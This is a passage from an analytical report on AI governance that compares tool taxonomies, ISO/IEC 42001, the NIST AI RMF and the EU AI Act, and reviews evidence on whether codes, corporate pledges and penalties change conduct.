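The conflict probably comes from labelling tools by the stage they address. Model Cards are among the five tools listed under problem formulation, but a patient who reads a published card can only find out what problem the developers set out to solve, because it is too late to change it. The claim about timing may well be right, but the grid is poor evidence for or against it because it does not record when people use a tool.

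#### What counted as validation

Kuehnert and colleagues report that 36.3% of the 226 tools had any validation. However, the paper's counts of 82 tools with validation and 151 without add up to 233. The 151 is probably a mistake for 144, which would bring the total to 226 and match the 63.7% the paper gives for tools without validation.

The standard for validation was low. A real-world pilot counted, but so did a test of the code or a hypothetical case study. The TAPS matrix would pass because of its heart-failure example, even though no such project took place. Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use Model Cards as an example. They classify its two sample cards as hypothetical case studies and cite later research which found that the emphasis on accuracy measures can lead people to overlook other harms.

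The standard was also strict because it counted only evidence in the tool's own documentation. The paper describes the Data Ethics Canvas as an unvalidated tool built by experts. The interviews with 22 of its users would not change that label, because other researchers carried them out. Kuehnert and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that busy organisations are unlikely to look for evidence elsewhere. Under this rule, 36.3% is a reasonable estimate of how often a tool comes with some evidence, but not of how many tools work.

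Several of the same researchers later built the assurance process described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which uses the six roles and reduces the nine stages to seven. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and separately interviewed six experts. This is better evidence than a hypothetical case study, but none of the 11 people they interviewed about the two systems came from an affected community, the group that the 2025 review had found most neglected. The researchers call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would follow organisations over time.

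### Newer results from 2026

In July 2026, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues published a larger sorting exercise, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, using an OECD catalogue that contained 938 tools in July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which label an AI system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. Papademas and colleagues cross-tabulated the tools by objective and type (technical, procedural or educational) and found that transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, security or environmental sustainability, and educational tools were the rarest type. The researchers used the OECD's labels without recoding the entries, so any errors in the catalogue carry over into their results.

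They also sorted the trust marks by lifecycle stage and intended user. Data scientists, developers and business leaders were the most frequent audiences, and policymakers and the public sector were much rarer. This broadly fits the Carnegie Mellon results, except that leaders do better. The results for stages partly contradict them:

| | Carnegie Mellon: validated tools | OECD catalogue: trust marks |
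|---|---|---|
| Planning | Little coverage | Little coverage |
| Data collection | Good coverage | Little coverage |
| Validation | Good coverage | Good coverage |
| Monitoring | Little coverage | Good coverage |

The most likely reason is that the two studies counted different things. Researchers write many tools for checking and correcting data, whereas certifiers usually inspect finished systems. The OECD study's abstract says that most "tools and certifications" concentrate on the later stages, but the study's analysis by stage covers only the 24 marks.

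*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning in live systems, also found more attention to controls after development than to early data work. It attributes this partly to its own focus on operations. Any general claim that the field neglects a certain stage therefore deserves caution, because it depends heavily on which documents the reviewers collected. The safest such claim is that early planning is neglected, since that appears in both columns of the table.

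### Three documents on three grids

Datasheets, Model Cards and Aletheia show how far the grids can be combined. The table gives their published positions:

| | CSET matrix | Carnegie Mellon grid | TAPS matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Development team; components and lifecycle | Developers; data collection, data processing, testing and validation | Strong on transparency, with gaps elsewhere |
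| Model Cards | Development team; components | Leaders, developers, end-users and affected communities; six stages from problem formulation to validation | Not mapped |
| Aletheia 2.0 | Governance team; characteristics | Not in the table of validated tools | Not mapped |

Only Datasheets appears in all three grids. Aletheia could be among the unvalidated tools that Kuehnert and colleagues do not list individually, or it may not have been in their sample.

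A tool's position on the CSET grid does not determine its position on the Carnegie Mellon grid, so the two grids measure different things. For example, the CSET cell for development teams and components contains both Model Cards and Data Statements, a form that describes whose language appears in a text dataset. On the Carnegie Mellon grid, Data Statements appear under designers and developers at only two stages, data collection and statistical modelling. Model Cards appear there under four roles at six stages, which is 24 of the 54 cells.

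The categories of people do not match either. CSET's governance team is not equivalent to Carnegie Mellon's leaders. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist is in CSET's governance row, but Kuehnert and colleagues list it under designers, developers and deployers, not leaders. Model Cards are in CSET's development row and are also listed under Carnegie Mellon's leaders. This is partly because CSET and Carnegie Mellon divide up jobs differently. Carnegie Mellon's designers include product managers, whom CSET puts in the development team, and compliance experts, whose work is closer to governance.

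A bigger reason is that people use the grids to find out different things. The CSET matrix shows who in an organisation can use a framework, the Carnegie Mellon grid shows whose tasks a tool addresses and at which stage, and the TAPS matrix shows what a framework covers. Even for a single line of a worksheet, the user in CSET's sense and the actors in the TAPS sense can be different people. For example, Aletheia has a principle on retraining, which in the heart-failure project could concern the nurses. A hospital executive would probably be the user, but the nurses would be actors because the project affects them.

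Converting from the other grids to TAPS would fail as well. The team could know that Datasheets addresses developers during data collection without knowing whether it includes a question about patients' consent. A TAPS cell about consent also does not show whether a developer or a manager should deal with it, or when.

Despite the limits on translation, the heart-failure team could use all three grids for separate jobs. The CSET matrix would point the executives to Aletheia and the data scientists to Datasheets. The Carnegie Mellon grid would show that the datasheet does not cover deployment and monitoring, and the TAPS questions would prompt the team to consider the insurers. But the team would have to read the documents to find out whether two of them require the same thing.

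## ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act: one taxonomy for rules of different legal force

The CSET matrix leaves out laws and formal standards, and the TAPS matrix has no row or column for penalties. Neither is much help to an organisation that must follow a standard, a government framework and a law at once. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) tries to fit the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the EU AI Act into a single taxonomy.

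One of Dhiman's examples is AI that scores credit applicants. Suppose a European bank trains such a model on its past loan records and uses the scores to decide who can borrow. The bank must obey the Act. It may also want an ISO certificate to show its business partners, and an American partner may ask whether it follows the NIST framework.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO/IEC (2023) present it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, for organisations that provide or use AI. A management system is a set of policies, roles and procedures. The standard therefore covers how the bank runs its AI work as a whole and does not set a pass mark for individual models.

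The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, which the older ISO standards on quality and information security also use. A bank that adopts the standard plans its measures, carries them out, checks whether they work and corrects what does not. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* says the bank must also work out who has an interest in its AI, what its own role is (provider or user, for example) and what the management system will cover. The coverage matters to anyone who relies on the bank's certificate, because if the bank limits the system to its customer-service chatbots, the certificate has no bearing on credit scoring.

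An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure that an organisation carries out and an auditor can check, such as keeping logs. The controls cover areas such as training data, the life cycle of an AI system and outside suppliers. The bank lists the ones it applies in its Statement of Applicability. It must also assess the impact of any AI system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, as credit scoring could.

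An accredited certification body then audits the bank. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Nobody can fine the bank for falling short of the standard, but it could lose the certificate and perhaps any customers who insist on one.

### The NIST framework

The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the American framework as voluntary and non-binding. NIST released it in January 2023. There is no certification, so organisations attest to their own alignment. The framework has four functions, which the bank could apply to its model as follows:

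- Govern: the bank makes named people responsible for the model and writes a policy on fair lending.
- Map: it describes what the model is for, how staff will use the score and who could lose out.
- Measure: it tests the model, for example by comparing error rates for men and women.
- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and keeps monitoring the model after launch.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: they are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. NIST does not specify how large a gap between men and women is too large. The bank has to set that limit itself, so two banks with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions while both following the framework.

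NIST is also revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice on the document. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Harmful bias, which the bank's comparison of men and women is meant to detect, is not on that list. But anyone who has mapped the framework onto another document will have to check the mapping against the new text. In July 2024, NIST also issued a supplement on generative AI that suggests more than 200 actions for 12 areas of risk.

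### The EU AI Act

An organisation's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role and on what the AI system is for. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses it. Importers and distributors have duties too. The bank is both provider and deployer, but if it had bought the model from a software company, that company would be the provider.

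The EU AI Act has four tiers of risk. It bans practices in the highest tier, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems, including chatbots, must meet transparency rules, and minimal-risk systems are largely unregulated.

A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III). According to slides on the Bank of Finland's website, the list's entry on credit covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The bank's credit model is therefore high-risk. The heart-failure model could also be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an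 outside assessment.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. The provider must also give deployers enough information to use the system properly, and must design the system so that people can oversee it. The system has to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. After release, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

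Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the high-risk requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, do this by internal control. The bank checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, without a notified body (an outside organisation with official authority to assess products). It is a little odd that this compulsory assessment needs no outside auditor when the voluntary ISO certificate does.

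#### Fines

Like the older GDPR, the Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher of the two applies. The table lists the GDPR's two levels of fines and the three that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives for the Act.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: basic principles and people's rights over their data | EUR 20 million | 4% |
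| GDPR: many organisational duties, such as keeping records | EUR 10 million | 2% |
| AI Act: banned practices | EUR 35 million | 7% |
| AI Act: duties of providers, deployers and others | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| AI Act: incorrect or misleading information for the authorities | EUR 7.5 million | 1% |

The 7% figure applies only to banned practices. If the bank has a turnover of EUR 2 billion, it could be fined up to EUR 60 million for breaching its duties as a provider, less than the EUR 80 million maximum for a serious GDPR breach. One mistake, such as training the model on data the bank had no right to use, might break both laws. An authority that sets a fine under the Act must then consider any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct.

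The lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. A lender with a turnover of EUR 20 million would risk at most EUR 600,000 for breaching a provider's duties, instead of EUR 15 million. Small mid-caps, the EU's term for firms that have slightly outgrown this category, now have the same protection except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million could therefore be fined up to EUR 3 million for breaching a provider's duties but up to EUR 35 million for a banned practice.

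Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital and a private clinic could use the same model under the same duties, but only the clinic might risk a fine.

#### The timetable since July 2026

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law came into force and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these main dates:

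- 2 February 2025: the first bans and the rules on AI literacy
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules, and the start of enforcement
- 2 December 2026: bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices

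Enforcement began only four months ago and covers the rules on general-purpose models, banned practices, transparency and AI literacy. Until December 2027, no authority can fine the bank for breaching the high-risk duties, so there is no record yet of how strictly authorities apply them.

The bank might avoid the duties for much longer than that. They apply to systems already on the market or in use at the start date only if the design later changes significantly. If the bank launched its model in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design, it would be exempt, even though a competitor launching an identical model in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

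The Omnibus also changed the strength of some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, and another amendment lets more organisations process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The bank could do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It would have to restrict access, record why it needed the data and delete the data afterwards.

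General-purpose models have a separate system of fines. The Commission can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office's officials may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

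### How guidance gains legal effect

A voluntary document can affect someone's legal position without becoming a law. Under the Act, harmonised standards can do this. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that covers some of the Act's requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets those requirements. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers (Article 40, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration*). A harmonised standard on data quality would not help the bank prove that its staff can oversee the model.

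ISO/IEC 42001 has moved a step closer to providing a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Slovenian standards institute, lists it with the prefix EN, which marks a European standard. For the presumption to apply, Article 40 also requires the standard's reference to be published in the Official Journal.

Codes of practice under the Act have a weaker effect. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code to help show that they comply, but the Omnibus states that these codes give no presumption of conformity. So "voluntary" can cover several levels of legal effect even within one law.

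In the United States, procurement has some of the same effect. Dhiman reports that federal agencies and buyers increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. A supplier that ignores the framework breaks no law but may lose the contract. If the contract requires the framework, a supplier that ignores it may face a legal claim from the customer. In a 2026 keynote about NIST's work, Schlenoff lists plans for more guidance on how agencies can use the framework to carry out instructions from the White House budget office. Agencies may then have to follow parts of the framework, even though it remains optional for everyone else.

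A statute can also reward compliance with guidance. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence. The accused company has to prove such a defence, but it can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true. This is less generous than the EU's presumption, which starts in the provider's favour. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. NIST's text did not change, but following it then gave companies less protection in a Colorado court, at least under that provision.

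### Dhiman's five layers and eight domains

Dhiman, a technical program manager in Virginia, published the taxonomy in August 2026. It has two parts. Five layers serve to compare the documents, and eight domains hold the practical work. The layers are easiest to follow with a single aim, such as preventing discrimination against the bank's applicants:

- Normative purpose is the reason for a rule. All three documents aim at trustworthy or responsible AI, and the Act adds the protection of fundamental rights.
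- Governance subject is what the rule applies to. For ISO it is the bank's management system, and for the Act it is the credit model and the bank's roles as provider and deployer.
- Risk logic is how someone decides that a system is risky. Under the Act, the bank checks a list, while under the NIST framework it measures the risk in context.
- Control architecture is what the bank has to do, such as examining the loan data for bias.
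- Evidence and assurance is the proof, such as a test report, a certificate or a declaration of conformity.

Each control is linked to the principle behind it and to the records that serve as evidence for it. Dhiman calls this the traceability spine. An auditor could trace a bias report back to the bank's commitment not to discriminate, and a designer could start from the commitment and work towards the report.

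The eight domains are topics on which all three documents have something to offer:

| Domain | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Quality management; duties of providers and deployers | Govern | Clauses on context and leadership |
| Risk and impact | Risk-management system | Map and Measure | Risk and impact assessments |
| Data | Data governance | Map and Measure | Controls on data |
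| Transparency and records | Technical documentation, logs and information for deployers | The "accountable and transparent" characteristic | Documented information; Statement of Applicability |
| Human oversight | Human oversight | Govern; how people and AI work together | Controls on oversight |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Requirements on the same three qualities | Three characteristics, including safety | Controls on the life cycle and security |
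| Monitoring | Monitoring after release; incident reports | Manage | Clauses on evaluation and improvement |
| Suppliers and general-purpose AI | Duties in the supply chain and for general-purpose models | Supplement on generative AI | Controls on suppliers |

Dhiman recommends that the bank first build an inventory of its AI systems and record each one's legal tier. The bank would then choose a set of controls for each tier, design records that can serve all three documents, and update everything as the model and the law change. The result would be a single register of controls that the bank could show to an ISO auditor, a business partner or a regulator. ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the structure, the NIST framework supplies the method for managing risk, and the Act sets the legal minimum.

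#### One bias test for three readers

Suppose the bank tests its model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 3% of the men and 6% of the women. The bank writes up the result, sets a target of halving the gap within a year, and keeps using the model.

The bank could file that report under all three documents because it is relevant to the Act's requirement to examine data for bias, NIST's Measure function and ISO's impact assessment. The Act's data requirement also needs other records, such as those showing where the loan data came from and whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants. Dhiman calls this a many-to-many mapping, in which one record serves several provisions and one provision needs several records.

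The three readers could also reach different verdicts on the same report. An ISO auditor might be satisfied, because the bank followed its procedure, found a problem and planned an improvement. Under the NIST framework, the verdict depends on the limit the bank set for itself. A regulator would check whether the model meets the law now, and might not accept a plan to halve the gap in a year. A table that placed the report in the "data" row for all three would be correct, but it could lead the bank to think it had nothing left to do.

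#### Why a certificate is not legal conformity

The bank's ISO certificate covers the organisation, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to a particular system. An auditor might inspect the records of three of the bank's 12 models and not check the credit-scoring model. The bank could also retrain that model the day after the audit and still hold a valid certificate. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act, and warns that doing so could create liability.

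The bank can also comply with the Act without an ISO certificate. Much of the paperwork for one will still help with the other. For example, the policies and training records behind the certificate could support the quality management system that the Act requires. But only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity with the Act, and only for the requirements it covers.

#### High-risk in law but low-risk when measured

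Suppose the bank uses the model only for overdrafts of up to EUR 200. Staff review every refusal within a day, and the model's error rates hardly differ between groups. A careful assessment under the NIST framework could find that little risk remains. The model is still high-risk under the Act, because its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as credit scoring does.

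A system can also cause serious harm without being classed as high-risk. Suppose the bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes 500 accounts a month, leaving some customers unable to pay their rent. Its measured harm could be much greater than the overdraft model's, but a system whose main purpose is fraud detection falls outside the high-risk category, as the law firm William Fry explains. Systems for detecting money laundering usually do too, unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness.

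Dhiman proposes recording the legal tier, the contextual measurement and the organisation's own assessment separately, and never letting a good measurement override the legal tier. This is probably the most useful idea in the taxonomy. If the bank averaged "high" and "low" into "medium", the label would match no set of duties in the Act and would hide the measured result. With separate entries, the bank can meet its legal duties on the overdraft model and still put most of its effort into the fraud detector.

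### Weak points in the taxonomy

Nobody has tested the taxonomy in the field, as Dhiman acknowledges. The paper is a conceptual study by one author, and its two examples (credit scoring and software that prioritises medical scans) are hypothetical. The credit example is one paragraph long, with no model, data or test results. Dhiman expects a single register to reduce duplicated work, which is plausible, but leaves measuring the reduction to future work. Until someone measures it, the bank cannot know whether the register would save more work than maintaining the links would add.

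The paper is also inconsistent about the governance subject of the NIST framework. One comparison table lists it as the risk-management function across the AI life cycle, and another lists it as the AI system and the context in which people use it. This matters because Dhiman treats the governance subject as one of the structural facts that a crosswalk (a table that matches the provisions of one document with those of another) must respect. If the subject is the system, the NIST framework is close to the Act, and the bank could reuse its records on the credit model fairly directly. If the subject is the risk-management function, the framework is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. The second table seems to fit the framework's emphasis on context better, but a user of the taxonomy should not have to choose between the two tables.

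The eight domains also have gaps. The domain table omits the Act's bans, even though they carry the highest fines. A bank that followed all four steps would probably notice a banned system when it recorded the legal tier, but one that used only the domains as a checklist could miss it. The table also doesn't name three of NIST's seven characteristics: explainability, privacy and fairness. The bank can deal with fairness under data or risk, as with the bias test, but its applicants' privacy has no obvious place. The TAPS matrix has a row for privacy. The bank must also obey the GDPR, which is not one of the three documents Dhiman reconciles.

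Dhiman describes the domains as "regulation-stable", meaning they should survive changes in the rules. The Omnibus moved the high-risk dates without requiring a new domain, which gives this claim some support. The new bans on sexual deepfakes did not require one either, but only because the table has no place for bans. The details go out of date faster than the domains. The paper incorporates the political agreement of May 2026 and counts 13 annexes in the Act, but the final text published in July added a fourteenth.

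The medical example needs an update for the same reason. Dhiman treats the scan software as subject to both the product rules and considerations under Annex III. The final Omnibus clarifies that if a system falls under both, the provider follows the conformity procedure in the product law. The hospital team would need to know this before deciding whether it could assess its heart-failure model internally.

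### Other attempts to join the documents

Dhiman reports that UGAF-ITS, a unified set of controls for intelligent transport systems, reduces the same three documents to 12 controls in eight domains. It is closer to a single checklist than Dhiman's taxonomy is, and by Dhiman's account it also merges the three risk verdicts that the taxonomy keeps separate. A short checklist is easier to use, and a single industry may be able to agree on what each control means. But the 12 controls have to cover ISO's 38 as well as the duties in the Act, so each must be fairly broad. A transport company that had ticked off one of them might still have to read the Act to find out its duties to the regulator.

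Both schemes have eight domains, but the match is weak evidence that the subject naturally divides that way or that a third team would also find eight. Dhiman says that the taxonomy's domains were derived independently, but elsewhere the paper bases them partly on earlier work that includes UGAF-ITS.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, also propose five layers, but theirs form a chain. A law sets a requirement, a standard makes it specific, an assessment procedure sets out how to check it, tools and metrics are used for the check, and a certificate confirms the result. For the bank, the law might require fair lending, the standard would define fairness for credit models, and the procedure would specify which groups to compare. The two schemes have little in common beyond the number of layers. Agarwal and Nene put ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework together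 in the standards layer, while Dhiman gives each a separate column because they apply to different things.

The chain is better at showing which links are missing. Agarwal and Nene applied it to AI incident reporting and found that most countries lacked legal mandates, common categories, procedures and certification. It also helps explain the Omnibus, in which the EU postponed a law because the standards in the next layer were not ready. But it would not help the bank decide whether one bias report could serve three readers, which is what Dhiman's taxonomy is for.

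NIST has published its own crosswalks between its framework and international standards. An organisation that already follows one document can use them to find the related parts of another quickly. Dhiman objects that crosswalks in general make documents look interchangeable by matching their provisions one by one. A row that pairs NIST's Measure function with the Act's data requirement would not show that the first is optional and the second will be enforceable from December 2027. Adding a column for legal force would fix that, but the table would still not distinguish assessing an organisation from assessing a model.

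The EU is preparing something like a crosswalk with legal force. The Omnibus requires the Commission to decide, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as particular requirements of the AI Act. The Commission can then limit those requirements for the products concerned, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. It could consider medical devices, for example. If it found that the rules for those devices already covered risk management well enough, the maker of a heart-failure model might have to meet only one set of requirements on that subject. Unlike Dhiman or NIST, the Commission has the authority to make one rule count as another, but it will still have to judge whether the two offer equivalent protection.

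## Whether penalties change conduct: a professional code, company pledges and a New York hiring law

Dhiman's taxonomy separates legal duties from voluntary ones. This distinction matters most if legal force changes what people do, and there is little good evidence on whether it does. An experiment with a professional code, a scoring of company pledges and the record of a New York law on hiring software each provide a little evidence, but none compares the same rule with and without a penalty.

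### How many frameworks are binding

Most new frameworks carry no penalty. Adams and colleagues report in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries, that 164 of 215 recent frameworks were non-binding. They give 150 of 197 elsewhere, but both proportions are 76%.

They also report that 78% of cases in the Global South (developing economies) were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. A case is one policy topic that a framework covers in one country, so a law that covers ten topics can add ten cases in every country where it applies. This is why the EU AI Act has a large effect on these percentages. Between the index's two editions, 76 cases gained enforceable protection, and the Act accounts for 51 of them. The index counts the Act as binding even though its high-risk duties are not yet enforceable.

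Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases with an active framework (66% in the North and 45% in the South). Even that figure may overstate what governments have done, because a training course can count as implementation. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops to implement a framework, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body.

The North has more binding rules and more implementation, but this doesn't show that binding rules cause implementation, because richer governments can also afford more staff to carry out a voluntary strategy. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the postponement of the EU's high-risk duties or the pledges companies made in late 2026.

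### An experiment with the ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes what software developers say they would do.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing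 one of two actions or answering "unsure".

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not in any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded two students who had apparently not looked at the code properly.

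In a university press release (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining a robust code admirable but said the team could not find any effect on decisions. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually fail to detect a shift of ten percentage points in a single scenario. The control group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. Finally, participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what people do when a manager is pressing them to finish.

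The experiment partly replicated a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no significant effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite several other studies, mostly from outside computing, in which people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions. The evidence therefore establishes only that reading this code made no large difference to these participants, not that codes are useless.

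Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them was willing to write the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing. Volkswagen had paid about USD 30 billion by then, so the result might reflect fear of punishment. It might equally reflect concern about the deaths from pollution, or a difference between students who follow the news and those who don't, since the researchers randomised who saw the professional code but not who knew about Volkswagen.

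### The 2023 White House commitments

Companies have more to lose than a student answering a questionnaire, and they make their promises in public. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The commitments included having outsiders test models, reporting what models can and cannot do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to copy a trained model.

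Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

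The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and the lower one fits the individual scores. The companies did best on watermarking and other ways to show where content came from, with an average of 92%. But some got full marks there only because they had no audio or image models for the commitment to cover.

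A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company might guard its weights well and say nothing, partly because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. The vague wording also made scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

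It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly reflect how the companies operated before they signed.

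A journalist's review on the first anniversary reached similar conclusions. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. The review found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

The commitments set no penalty for a company that signed and then did nothing. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor the companies, so it might not have known if one failed to act. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as success, match each promise to the kind of company making it, and let the public verify the results, for example through a report after six months.

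### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two sets of pledges from late 2026 follow this advice to different degrees. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates at first. In December the White House published these deadlines, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

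- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Most of these are more precise than the 2023 commitments. Anyone could check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, if the company makes the name public. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and receive no findings for years. The pledge to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because a company that holds no meeting can say that it aimed to.

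The quality of the auditors also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is still good, because a company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

A signer that does nothing by the deadline will have broken a public promise, but the Accord sets no fine. The company might lose customers or political goodwill, and it might also prompt regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. That threat may not be very strong, because *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch,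 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The Paris Call of 9 November is broader and vaguer. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers of the most advanced models to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decide that an evaluation is not appropriate. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text contains no deadlines or penalties.

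One sentence sounds much stricter, committing the signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. But a company must follow a country's binding standards anyway, and it has nothing to comply with if the country has none.

Even the list of signers is uncertain. Government.nl names nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. If Sakana AI ignored the declaration, a critic would first have to establish that the company had signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

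### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 does have fines. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. The city council passed it in 2021, and employers have had to comply since 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

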